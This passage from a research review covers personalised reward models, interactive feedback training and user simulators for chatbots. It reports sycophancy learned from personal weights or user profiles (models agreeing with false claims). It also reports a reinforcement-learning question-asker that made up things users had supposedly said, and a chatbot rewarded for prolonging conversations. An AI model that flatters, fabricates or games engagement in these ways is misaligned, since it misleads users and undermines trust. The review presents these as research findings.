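The first part rewards correct predictions of which reply the user preferred. In the second part, q is the encoder's distribution for this user and p is the distribution assumed before seeing any choices. The KL divergence penalizes differences between the two, so q moves far from p only when the user's choices provide enough evidence for it. β sets the strength of this penalty and is unrelated to the limit on changes to the chatbot's policy.

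With little feedback, the encoder may learn to produce much the same distribution for everyone. The reward model then ignores z and becomes a pooled reward model again. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, try to prevent this by combining the hidden variable with shared features. In their method, VRF, each past choice gives an estimate μⱼ of the user's tastes and a variance σⱼ², which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The software combines them so that clearer choices count for more:

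μ = sum of (μⱼ / σⱼ²) / sum of (1 / σⱼ²)

Suppose a clear choice gives an estimate of 2 for a user's liking for brevity, with a variance of 0.5, and an ambiguous choice gives −1, with a variance of 2. The combined estimate is 1.4, while a plain average would be 0.5. VRF then compares the user with 8 or 12 preference types learned from the population and gives the most weight to the features of the closest types.

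Once a language model had processed the user's choices, VRF took 0.6 milliseconds to infer the weights. Methods that fit the weights by repeated updates took 83 to 114 milliseconds.

### Examples in the prompt and updates on the spot

Developers can also use in-context learning. They put a user's past comparisons in the reward model's prompt, labelled "chosen" and "rejected", and the model uses them to predict the user's tastes. The reward is r(x, y, C), where C is the set of comparisons, and there are no parameters to fit for each user.

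Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that such models make little use of the labels. When they swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the examples, which reversed the correct prediction, an average of 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the examples in some way, since including them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one case. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had asked. Instructing the models to pay attention to the labels did not consistently help.

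Their alternative, P-TTT, uses the comparisons to change a small part of the reward model just before it scores a new reply:

Wᵢ = W₀ + η × sum of v(kⱼ⁺ − kⱼ⁻)ᵀ

W₀ is a shared table of weights inside the model, and Wᵢ is user i's version. The vectors kⱼ⁺ and kⱼ⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies in comparison j. The vector v is a direction associated with higher rewards, and η is the step size. After the update, a new reply scores higher if its representation is similar to those of replies the user chose, and lower if it is similar to those of replies the user rejected. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reverses the update, and doing so changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions.

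Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) proved in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simplified language model learning in context can mispredict some new users even with unlimited examples of their choices. The model converts choices into weights by a fixed linear rule, but the true relationship is curved, so a rule that suits the training users can be wrong for someone with different tastes. They call adaptation from choices alone "fundamentally impossible", but that claim is broader than their proof, because fitting the weights directly under the Bradley–Terry model would recover them from enough varied choices.

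Their remedy is to record response times, which Echenique and colleagues used to estimate average preferences. Under the same psychological model of decisions:

(φ(A) − φ(B)) · θᵢ = average choice / (2 × average response time)

A choice counts as +1 for A and −1 for B. Sun and colleagues tested the idea on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Using response times raised accuracy for people outside the training data from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices, and from 58% to 61% with four. The formula needs averages, so the researchers treated several participants as one new type of person, and the results may not carry over to individuals.

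### How many comparisons one person must provide

A rough calculation shows why four choices give so little information. If a user is close to indifferent and the two replies in each comparison differ by 1 on a single feature, the estimate of that feature's weight after n comparisons has a standard error of about 2/√n, or about 1 after four.

| Comparisons about one feature | Standard error of the weight | Smallest clear difference from the population |
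|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last column uses the common rule that a difference should be at least two standard errors. A difference of 0.4 raises a preference from 50% to 60%, a mild taste of the kind many users probably have. At the rate of feedback in the Google study, 100 comparisons would take more than two years, and each additional feature would need its own comparisons.

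### Large gains with simulated users

Personalised reward models do well when the users are simulated. The table shows how often each model predicted which of two replies the user preferred.

| Simulated users | Number of users | Comparisons available per user | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two types, one valuing helpfulness and one honesty (P-TTT) | 2 | 4 | 49.9% | 75.4% |
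| Four types (P-TTT) | 4 | 4 | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM, with tastes built from ten reward models (P-TTT) | 120 | 4 | 48.8% | 61.3% |
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes (VRF) | 2,000 | 9 for new users, 45 for others | 90.4% | 95.3% |

These users follow a fixed rule and never make mistakes, and the researchers decide how much they disagree. The pooled model scored 49% in one PersonalLLM test and 90% in the other. In the test where it scored 90%, Lee and colleagues paired the best of eight replies for each user with the worst, and even users with very different tastes can often agree on which of those two is better.

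### Small gains with real people

Three public datasets record which real person made each choice. In PRISM, people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the models' replies. In TL;DR, paid annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. Community Alignment contains comparisons from people in five countries.

| Study | Dataset | People | Comparisons available per person | Pooled model | Personalised model |
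|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues (MRM) | PRISM | 1,287 | From about 3 conversations | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Cai and colleagues (MRM) | TL;DR | 40 | 50 for new users, 100 for others | 67.8% | 68.8% |
| Lee and colleagues (VRF) | PRISM | 1,246 | About 9 | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Lee and colleagues (VRF) | TL;DR | 40 | 50 for new users, 150 for others | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Community Alignment | 200 | Median of 225, including test data | 67% | 67% |

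The gains are between zero and two percentage points. Cai and colleagues also report 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% on TL;DR, but those versions of MRM used a newer underlying reward model than the pooled model did. The table compares only models built on the same underlying reward model.

Other personalised methods often did worse than pooling. In Lee and colleagues' tests, VPL scored below the pooled model on every dataset. In Cai and colleagues' tests on PRISM, LoRe scored 63.0% and PAL, which describes each user as a mixture of typical users, scored 61.5%.

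In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted 21 TL;DR annotators into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, only slightly better than the 52.1% for a single model. Clustering helped far more in Gopinadh and colleagues' simulation, where the artificial raters had sharply different tastes.

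Even when a personalised model beats the pooled model, the gain may come from better training of the shared weights rather than from learning about each user. Eldagla and colleagues separated the two effects by setting every personal deviation to zero after training. The full model was 3.0 points more accurate than the reward model they had started from, and removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so nearly all the improvement came from the shared weights. If they had compared the full model only with the original reward model, personalisation would have looked useful.

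The personal part added nothing even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons, and removing the penalty on large deviations did not help. The researchers found no reliable benefit on PRISM either. Their method could detect strong enough personal tastes, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when they planted two opposite preferences in the PRISM data. The real tastes in these datasets may be weaker than the planted ones or take a form that the shared features do not capture. Cai and colleagues, however, found that accuracy rose as new users supplied more examples, so their small gain may be partly personal.

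Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the code released with LoRe. The code stored each chosen reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward model could identify the rejected reply by its punctuation. When they fixed the formatting, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it had started from.

Larger models are not an easy solution. Replacing VRF's 0.6-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on PRISM by 0.7 points and made training take more than five times as long. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised reward models, likewise found that size does not guarantee better personalisation.

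Some of the errors are also unavoidable. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that people record their own preference wrongly 20% of the time. If so, a perfect model of each person would predict only 80% of their recorded choices.

### New users, storage and privacy

For a user with no recorded choices, the software can use the population's weights. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests, these worked as well for new people as for those in the training data. Fitting personal weights to a new user's first five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. With more comparisons, personal weights only matched the accuracy of the population's weights.

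Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about learning from little data. With one comparison from each new PRISM user, VRF was 1.9 points more accurate than PAL, its closest personalised competitor. Developers may also be able to do without labelled comparisons from the individual user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a model for ranking replies that matched VPL on three datasets without them. A few well-chosen questions can also shorten the cold start.

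Methods with few personal weights need little storage. MRM needs two numbers per user, so a million users would take up about 8 megabytes at four bytes per number. A full copy of a 4-billion-parameter chatbot for just one person would take up about a thousand times as much space.

Privacy is harder to protect because choices between replies can reveal a person's values and habits. Cai and colleagues warn that a model's replies may expose this information even after developers remove user IDs. They suggest anonymising the data, storing as little as possible and limiting how long developers keep it.

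When a method fits personal weights, developers can delete the user's comparisons afterward and keep only the weights. In-context learning needs the comparisons, which may include private conversations, every time it scores a reply. But even a few weights can be sensitive, for example if one shows a strong liking for religious language. Deleting a user's weights also doesn't remove that user's influence on the shared features.

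### Users unlike the training population

Shared features can represent only the tastes they were trained to capture. If a user cares mostly about humour and no feature measures it, the software will treat that user's choices as noise or attribute them to something else, such as informality. In the PersonalLLM test with the most varied tastes, a shared-feature method called PReF predicted 94.4% of choices by users in its training data. For new users, it predicted 81.1%, compared with 90.5% for the pooled model.

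MRM gives extra weight to poorly predicted users to help with this, but the effect was small. On PRISM, the weighting raised average accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%.

Chance could explain much of the shortfall, so an accuracy below 50% doesn't necessarily mean the model had these people's tastes backwards. Suppose the model's true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had 15 test comparisons. The lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%. To identify people whom the model really fails, researchers would have to select them using one set of choices and measure its accuracy on another.

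A safer approach is to make the model less confident about users whose preferences are unclear. VRF does this when a user's choices are few or conflicting. On PRISM, VRF's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. A developer could then fall back on the population's weights when the personal estimate is too uncertain.

### A reward model that learns to flatter

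Personal weights can also capture a user's liking for flattery. Suppose the reward model has a third feature, which is 1 when a reply agrees with the user and 0 when it doesn't. Its weight starts at 0, and the user picks the agreeing reply in all four comparisons. One update with a step size of 0.5 raises the weight to 1.0. If training then adapts the chatbot to this user with a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the odds of an agreeing reply rise by a factor of e², or about 7. A chatbot that agreed 20% of the time that Sydney is the capital of Australia would then agree 65% of the time.

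How much people's choices favour agreement depends on the setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable reply by margins of 11 and 9 percentage points. In the third, Community Alignment, the margin was 1.5 points. Much of this preference was harmless, because it was often strongest when the user was right.

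It was not always harmless. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where people judge replies to their own prompts, but −2 points in Community Alignment. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement more when judging replies to their own messages, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

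The closest experiment on personalised systems gave the chatbot a user profile but did not change the reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from synthetic users, containing claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. They measured how often 14 language models agreed when they should have corrected or questioned the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Someone else's profile made little difference.

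The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). The effect was smaller when a long, unrelated conversation came between the profile and the message. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, with exceptions such as Llama 4 Scout. These results are a warning about personalisation in general, but a reward model with only a few personal weights might behave differently.

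Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a question calls for factual correction. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a safety model that is the same for everyone. Developers could apply the same principle inside the reward model by letting personal weights change only style:

reward for user i = shared reward + style features · δᵢ

Here δᵢ is the user's personal deviation. Accuracy would stay in the shared reward, in line with Gârbacea's proposal to personalise tone and length but not facts.

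This requires features with known meanings, which learned features usually lack. Eldagla and colleagues point out that software can mix the learned features in countless ways without changing any prediction, so there may be no single feature for agreement that developers could switch off. They also tried to locate concepts inside the reward model using contrasting examples written by language models, but for repetition, examples from two language models pointed in opposite directions.

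Choosing the style features by hand would avoid that problem, but a harmless-sounding feature can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and the instructions rewarded replies that "validate their views". A small model trained on them agreed inappropriately 6.0 percentage points more often than one trained on instructions for the opposite quality. So developers would have to test a "supportive" feature on users' false claims before letting anyone's choices increase its weight.

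## Keeping the user in the loop during training

If one of the four choices in the brevity example may have been recorded wrongly, the choices can't show whether the user prefers casual or formal replies. A chatbot that is still talking to the user can ask for one more choice, between a casual reply and a formal one, because another question about length wouldn't help. If the software records 20% of choices wrongly, the user's answer favours one preference over the other by odds of four to one.

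In human-in-the-loop training, the system acts, a person responds, and the response changes the system before it acts again. The system can therefore save its questions for cases where it is uncertain. The same person also sees the next reply, so their reaction can show whether a correction worked. But every question takes up the user's time, so a good method has to learn a lot from each answer.

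### A telephone system that learned from its callers

Developers of early spoken dialogue systems mostly trained them on simulated callers, because reinforcement learning could need around 100,000 conversations. *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, 2011) describes a system trained on live calls instead, which gave information about some 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge.

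The researchers recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave each one a task, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of the call, the caller pressed 1 for success or 0 for failure. The reward was again 20 points for success, minus one per turn. The system began by acting at random and updated its policy after every call.

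The software learned quickly because it used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown quantity from similar cases and calculates how uncertain the estimate is. It estimated the total reward to expect from an action at a given point in the call. At each turn, it drew a random value for every action from the range that the evidence allowed, then took the action with the highest value. It sometimes chose untried actions because their ranges were wide, but it seldom chose actions that had repeatedly gone badly, because their ranges were low and narrow. Callers therefore rarely had to put up with those bad actions.

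After 680 calls, callers reported success about as often as they did with a policy trained on simulated callers. The simulator had taken several person-years to build.

The researchers kept the system learning for 24 days, by which time 252 people had made 2,960 calls. Its performance rose and fell instead of levelling off, and after about 1,500 calls the callers' ratings no longer corresponded to how many tasks the system had completed.

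| Measure | Random policy | Policy learning from live calls | Policy trained on simulated callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Caller reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| System gave all the required information | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Complete calls that callers rated a success | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Incomplete calls that callers rated a success | 26% | 57% | 68% |

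In the live calls, about a third of the reported successes were for incomplete tasks. The system wasn't always at fault, because some callers forgot to ask for the postcode. But callers were much more likely to miss a failure when the system otherwise behaved sensibly. Ratings therefore became less informative as the policy improved.

To measure how much inaccurate ratings hurt training, Gašić and colleagues took 1,952 of the calls and found that the rating matched the actual outcome in 1,362. They trained one policy on all the calls and another on the 1,362 with accurate ratings. The second did better in simulation despite having less data. Real services can't filter calls this way because they don't know in advance what each caller wants.

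### Asking for a rating only when it is needed

Five years later, members of the same Cambridge group reduced the number of ratings needed for training. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained the reward model and the dialogue policy at the same time. A neural network condensed each call into 64 numbers, and a Gaussian process used them to estimate the probability that the caller would report success.

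If the estimate was between 15% and 85%, the system asked for a rating. Otherwise, it used its own prediction as the reward. It asked after every call at the start and narrowed the range over the first 50 calls. This approach is called active learning because the software chooses which examples need a label. The reward model also allowed for some ratings being wrong.

The researchers compared four ways of setting the reward, training three policies with each.

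| Source of the reward | Reported success, calls 400–500 | Reported success, calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Model trained on 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0% | Not tested |
| Only ratings that matched the assigned task | 85.0% | Not tested |

Active learning needed about 150 ratings per policy over 850 calls, 82% fewer than if every call had been rated. In the later calls, it performed statistically significantly better than using every rating, probably because the reward model smoothed out careless ratings. The method that kept only matching ratings needed about 700 calls to obtain 500 usable ones.

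All these success rates come from callers' own reports, and the 2011 experiment showed that callers overstated success. The experiment measured how many ratings training needed but not how much effort callers saved, because the researchers collected ratings even when the system didn't need them, to compare with the predictions.

Across these 2,096 calls, the reward model predicted about 95% of the ratings correctly, compared with 90% for always guessing success. But it identified only 52% of the 204 calls that callers rated as failures. It classified the other 98 or so as successes with high confidence, so the system never asked those callers what had gone wrong.

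If users with unusual tastes have conversations that look like those of satisfied users, the system will confidently classify them as satisfied, even when they are not. This is a serious weakness for these users. Developers could reduce it by also asking for a rating after a small random sample of conversations.

### Feedback on a single action

A rating at the end of a call leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved. Shah, Hakkani-Tür and Heck, in *Interactive reinforcement learning for task-oriented dialogue management*, a 2016 study from Google, let the user approve or reject individual actions instead. Their software keeps a tally for each action in each situation, and converts it into a probability that the action is the best one:

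P(best action) = C^δ / (C^δ + (1 − C)^δ)

Here δ is the number of approvals minus the number of rejections, and C is the assumed chance that any one reaction is correct. With C at 0.75, a lead of one approval gives a probability of 75%, a lead of two gives 90% and a lead of four gives 99%. The software multiplies these probabilities by those of the ordinary policy, so feedback changes what the system does next without being converted into a reward.

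The researchers tested this on simulated customers looking for a restaurant. Partway through training, the customers began asking a kind of question new to the system, such as whether a restaurant had a lunch menu. The system learned much faster how to answer when it used the tally than when it treated the same feedback as a reward of plus or minus 0.5. With C at 0.95, the system needed 10,000 conversations to match one trained on 5,000 expert conversations, and 46,000 to match one trained on 10,000.

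The simulated feedback was always correct, but real users may disagree with each other, and the formula would treat that disagreement as error. If seven people approve of an action and three reject it, the lead is four and the formula gives a 99% probability that the action is best, even for the three who rejected it. Keeping a separate tally for each user would avoid this, but most tallies would stay close to zero.

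### Clarify, act, correct

Separate records are more useful when each answer contains more than a yes or a no. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, a study from Meta and Princeton, built an assistant called PAHF that keeps written notes on each user. One of their examples follows a user called Kate over three days:

1. Kate asks for a drink. The assistant has no notes on Kate, so it asks which one and records the answer, Coke.
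2. Kate is sleepy and asks for a drink. The assistant brings Coke, and Kate explains that tea is better at such times. The assistant adds this to its notes.
3. Kate is sleepy again, and the assistant brings tea. Kate's taste has changed to coffee, so Kate corrects the assistant and it revises the note.

On the second day, the assistant over-generalised within one person's preferences by applying what Kate had said to a situation Kate had not meant. The mistake on the third day came from preference drift. Being able to ask before acting would probably not have prevented either mistake, since the assistant had a relevant note and no reason to doubt it.

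For every request, the software looks up the few notes closest in meaning to the request and the situation. After the user answers or objects, a language model checks whether the message reveals a preference worth keeping. If it does, the model summarises the preference and either merges the summary with a similar note or adds a new one.

None of this changes the underlying language model's weights, but it counts as training in the sense that the user's response changes how the system handles the next request. Because the change is stored in notes, Kate's correction cannot affect anyone else's drinks. But the notes don't improve the model's ability to use them. When Liang and colleagues kept the same method but replaced GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-4.1, success on household tasks rose from 70.5% to 82.3%.

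### Why the assistant needs both kinds of feedback

Liang and colleagues support the design with two propositions. Both count mistakes over T rounds, where a round is one request and one action.

**Questions before acting.** Suppose the user's preferences stay the same, but a share γ of the rounds is ambiguous, meaning that even the best guess has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. An assistant that never asks makes a number of mistakes proportional to γT. If it asks k questions with m possible answers each, and every answer divides the remaining chance of error by at least m, the expected number of mistakes in those rounds is at most:

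γ × T × m^(−k)

If 30 of 100 rounds are ambiguous and each question has four possible answers, the limit is 7.5 mistakes (30 × 1/4) after one question and about 1.9 (30 × 1/16) after two.

The proof assumes that users always answer truthfully and that the assistant can always find a question that divides the possibilities well. If 20% of users' answers were wrong and the assistant accepted them all, about 6 of the 30 ambiguous rounds would go wrong, even if each needed only one question.

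**Corrections after acting.** Suppose instead that no round looks ambiguous, but the user's preferences change up to K times. An assistant that never learns from corrections makes mistakes in proportion to T. An assistant that updates after its first mistake following each change makes at most K mistakes.

In the proof, a user wants one drink until a random round and another from then on. The requests sound the same throughout, so the assistant can't tell from them when the change happened. Without corrections, its best plan is to serve the first drink for half the rounds and then switch, which averages 25 mistakes in 100 rounds, compared with one mistake when the user corrects it.

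The second proposition depends on the assistant asking questions only when it is unsure. An assistant that occasionally asked "Is it still tea?" would also notice the change, but it would ask many unnecessary questions. The limit of one mistake also requires the user to object immediately. If a user corrects only one mistake in ten, the assistant will make ten mistakes, on average, before it learns of the change.

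### Testing the assistant on changed preferences

The researchers tested PAHF in two settings. In the first, a household robot fetched and put away objects for 40 users. In the second, a shopping assistant chose among three products, or none, for 20 users. Each test had four phases:

1. The assistant starts with no notes and learns from feedback.
2. It handles new tasks for the same users without any feedback.
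3. The users' preferences change, and the assistant repeats the tasks from the first phase with feedback.
4. It handles new tasks under the changed preferences, again without feedback.

The second and fourth phases show how useful the notes are on their own. The table gives the share of tasks each version of the assistant completed correctly.

| Version | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
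|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Outdated notes can be worse than none. After users' preferences changed, the household assistant that could only ask questions did worse than the one without notes, because it relied on its old notes and stopped asking questions. In the shopping test, however, every version with notes scored higher after the change than before. The new preferences may have been easier to learn, or the extra practice may have helped.

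Most of the improvement came from corrections. Adding questions raised the final shopping score by 3.4 points and the household score by half a point, which is within the margin of error. Questions mainly helped the assistant make fewer mistakes early on, before it had received many corrections.

All 60 users were simulated and corrected every mistake. Real users are much less reliable, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that PAHF doesn't handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. They also limited the assistant to one question per task to avoid burdening the user, so the tests don't show whether a second question would reduce mistakes as much as the formula predicts.

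Long records are also difficult to use because the assistant has to decide which parts matter. *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a small program for each user that selects past records and guides another model in applying them. With the smallest of three answering models, this method scored 54.5 on a test of personalised assistance, compared with 48.6 for the next best method. But the program is based on logs, which mix lasting preferences with temporary needs and accidents. Someone who looked at children's bicycles last week may have a child or may have needed a single birthday present, and the assistant could find out by asking.

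### Choosing questions for a new user

With a new user, the system faces the cold-start problem. It has no notes to look up, and it could ask about dozens of things. But people's preferences tend to be correlated, so an answer about one can help predict others.

Suppose 70% of users are casual and 30% are formal. A chatty tone appeals to 80% of casual users and 10% of formal ones, while formal definitions appeal to 10% of casual users and 90% of formal ones. Before the system asks anything, it estimates a 34% chance that a new user wants formal definitions. If the user says no to a chatty tone, the chance that they are a formal user rises from 30% to 66%, and the chance that they want formal definitions rises to 63%. It is then sensible to ask about definitions next. If the user had said yes, humour might be a better topic for the next question.

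*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAPE, a method that learns how preferences go together from other users' complete profiles. CAPE asks each new user up to five questions, choosing them to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. It then predicts the user's whole profile and passes it to a language model, which writes the answer.

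The researchers tested CAPE on four kinds of question, with simulated users who each cared about only two to four features of the answer. In the table, 0 is the score of an answer written with no information about the user, and 100 is the score of one written with the user's true profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model instructed to ask useful questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
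| Language model trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| Average user's profile, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise CAPE's lead over reinforcement learning, with an average score of 80.8 against 68.5. But asking five questions scored only four to six points higher than asking none and using the average profile. Careful selection of the questions contributed little of that gain, since random questions closed 21% of the gap between the average profile and the true one, compared with 24% for CAPE's choices. Most of the gain came from using each answer to predict other preferences.

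Reinforcement learning did badly because it again fitted the average user, this time in its choice of questions. In the mathematics test, it asked everyone the same sequence of questions, whatever they answered. In one medical example, eight users with different preferences got the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. Because the reward came only at the end of each conversation, training had little evidence about which questions had helped, and it produced a sequence that worked passably for the population as a whole.

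When the researchers made the simulated users more talkative, the reinforcement learning system also learned to exploit them by making up things they had supposedly said earlier. The simulated users went along with this, but a person would be more likely to object.

CAPE's predictions can over-generalise too. Somebody who dislikes both a chatty tone and formal definitions would get the definitions unless the system asked about them. A company would also need to collect complete profiles from many real people before it could use the method.

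### Simulated users as training partners

Most of these experiments used simulated users because they are cheap and always available. Whether a chatbot trained this way also suits real people depends on how closely the simulated users resemble them.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They trained copies of a small chatbot with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages from WildChat. LLM judges scored each conversation, and the score served as the reward.

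The researchers then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two of the chatbots side by side. At every turn, the participants chose the reply they preferred. The table also shows results on WildBench.

| Comparison | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users, against the original chatbot | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Trained with users based on real messages, against the original | 68.4% | 58.1% |
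| Trained with users based on real messages, against role-played users | 63.9% | 57.3% |

Training with role-played users raised the chatbot's score in conversations with them from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but real people liked it no better than the original. Testing with the simulator used in training would not have shown this lack of improvement. Using a larger language model as the role-player did not help significantly, but a larger version of the simulator based on real messages produced a better chatbot.

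Even the best of these chatbots in the human test was trained with the same reward for every user. Some participants praised its organised, comprehensive replies, and others found them too long. A win rate of 58% means people preferred the original chatbot's reply in about four choices out of ten, counting ties as half.

Role-played users are unrealistic in several ways. *AutoSim* (2026) compared them with people using a conversational search system. The role-played users wrote 37.5 words per message, and the real users wrote 12.8. Telling the role-played users to be brief changed the length of their messages, but software could still easily tell the two groups apart.

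Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. Compared with these people, the users simulated by 31 language models were too cooperative, gave too much information at once, and seldom pushed back when the assistant made a mistake. They also gave higher ratings. GPT-5.1, for example, overestimated how human the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

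On the researchers' index of realism, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. UserLM-8B, which learned from real WildChat messages, scored only 62.0, although the same approach succeeded in Suh and colleagues' experiment. The difference may be due to UserLM-8B's fairly small size, or to its training on open-ended chats, which may not prepare a simulator to play an airline customer with a fixed goal.

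The index also compares whole groups on measures such as how often people are polite. A simulator could match the average by making every customer moderately polite, even if real customers are either very polite or quite rude. A chatbot trained with these simulated customers would get no practice serving either kind of real customer.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with simulated users who left out important details served such users no better than agents trained with simulated users who gave full information. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead uses real conversations with agents to teach a simulator how users respond, then keeps the simulator fixed while training a new agent. But the agent may change so much during training that the recorded conversations no longer show how people would react to it.

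### A simulated user who may leave

A realistic simulator can still give the wrong reward. In *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) started with 3.4 million conversations between 250,000 players and characters in an online game. They trained a language model to imitate individual players, giving it two of a player's past conversations as examples. After each chatbot reply, the simulated player produced a probability of ending the conversation. The reward was 1 minus that probability, after an adjustment that made the player gradually harder to please.

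The simulator was good at predicting when players would leave. The length of its conversations correlated at 0.74 with the length of the real ones, compared with −0.46 before it learned from players.

Five experts then held 20 conversations with each of several chatbots without knowing which was which. Conversations with the new chatbot, which had been rewarded in training for keeping people talking, averaged 4.95 exchanges, compared with 4.53 for the version without reinforcement learning. But the experts rated it no more engaging, at 2.77 out of 4 against 2.79.

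### How much the loop helps real users

Asking users for feedback at the right moment reduces how much feedback training needs, by 82% in the Cambridge calls, but it doesn't give each user more influence. All 150 ratings in that experiment went into one shared reward, so a caller who wanted something unusual was still outnumbered.

The same happens with clarifying questions if developers train a pooled reward model on everyone's answers. PAHF avoids this by keeping separate notes for each user. CAPE uses other people's data only to predict which preferences go together, and builds each user's profile from their own answers. A system with personal reward weights could choose which comparisons to show a user in a similar way.

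Questions and corrections also suit ambiguity and preference drift, but the evidence for this comes from users who answered truthfully and objected to every mistake. Approval bias remains, since a caller who wrongly thinks the system has completed the task will say it succeeded when asked.

The effort can add up. If 30% of requests are ambiguous and the chatbot asks two questions about each, someone who makes 300 requests a month has to answer 180 questions. Many people would rather fix an occasional wrong answer. A developer could reserve questions for cases where a mistake is expensive, such as booking a flight, and have the chatbot guess when the user can easily ask for another version.

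Few of these systems learned directly from people:

| Study | Source of feedback during training | Other evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Gašić and colleagues | 252 paid callers | Paid callers tested two other policies |
| Su and colleagues | Paid callers, over 2,550 calls with active learning | Paid callers tested three other rewards |
| Shah and colleagues | Simulated users | None |
| Liang and colleagues | Simulated users | None |
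| Bose and colleagues | Simulated users | Human checks of the benchmark |
| Suh and colleagues | Simulated users and LLM judges | 283 people compared the finished chatbots |
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated users | Conversations of 250,000 players, and ratings by five experts |

The two Cambridge experiments used real callers, but the researchers told them what to look for. A caller pressed 1 to report finding a pub with a television, even if they would rather have gone somewhere quiet.

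## How to test whether a model fits individual users

Suppose a company tests two chatbots on 100 users. Eighty of them share the majority's tastes and 20 want something different. The table shows the share of replies that satisfy each group.

| Users | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 in the majority | 90% | 75% |
| 20 in the minority | 20% | 75% |
| All 100 | 76% | 75% |

Model A has the higher average satisfaction, but four out of five of its replies to the minority are unsatisfactory. A model that satisfied each user 76% of the time would have the same average, so the average cannot reveal over-generalisation. An A/B test based on average ratings has this weakness as well as the approval bias that hid ChatGPT's sycophancy.

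In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the dataset they introduced to simulate groups of Americans choosing one language model for everyone by its average rating. The models chosen by groups of 100 white people suited the population as a whole at least as well as those chosen by representative groups of 100 people, but they served non-white people worse.

### Scoring each user separately

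A test of individual fit needs a separate score for each user, and several comparisons to explain what the scores mean:

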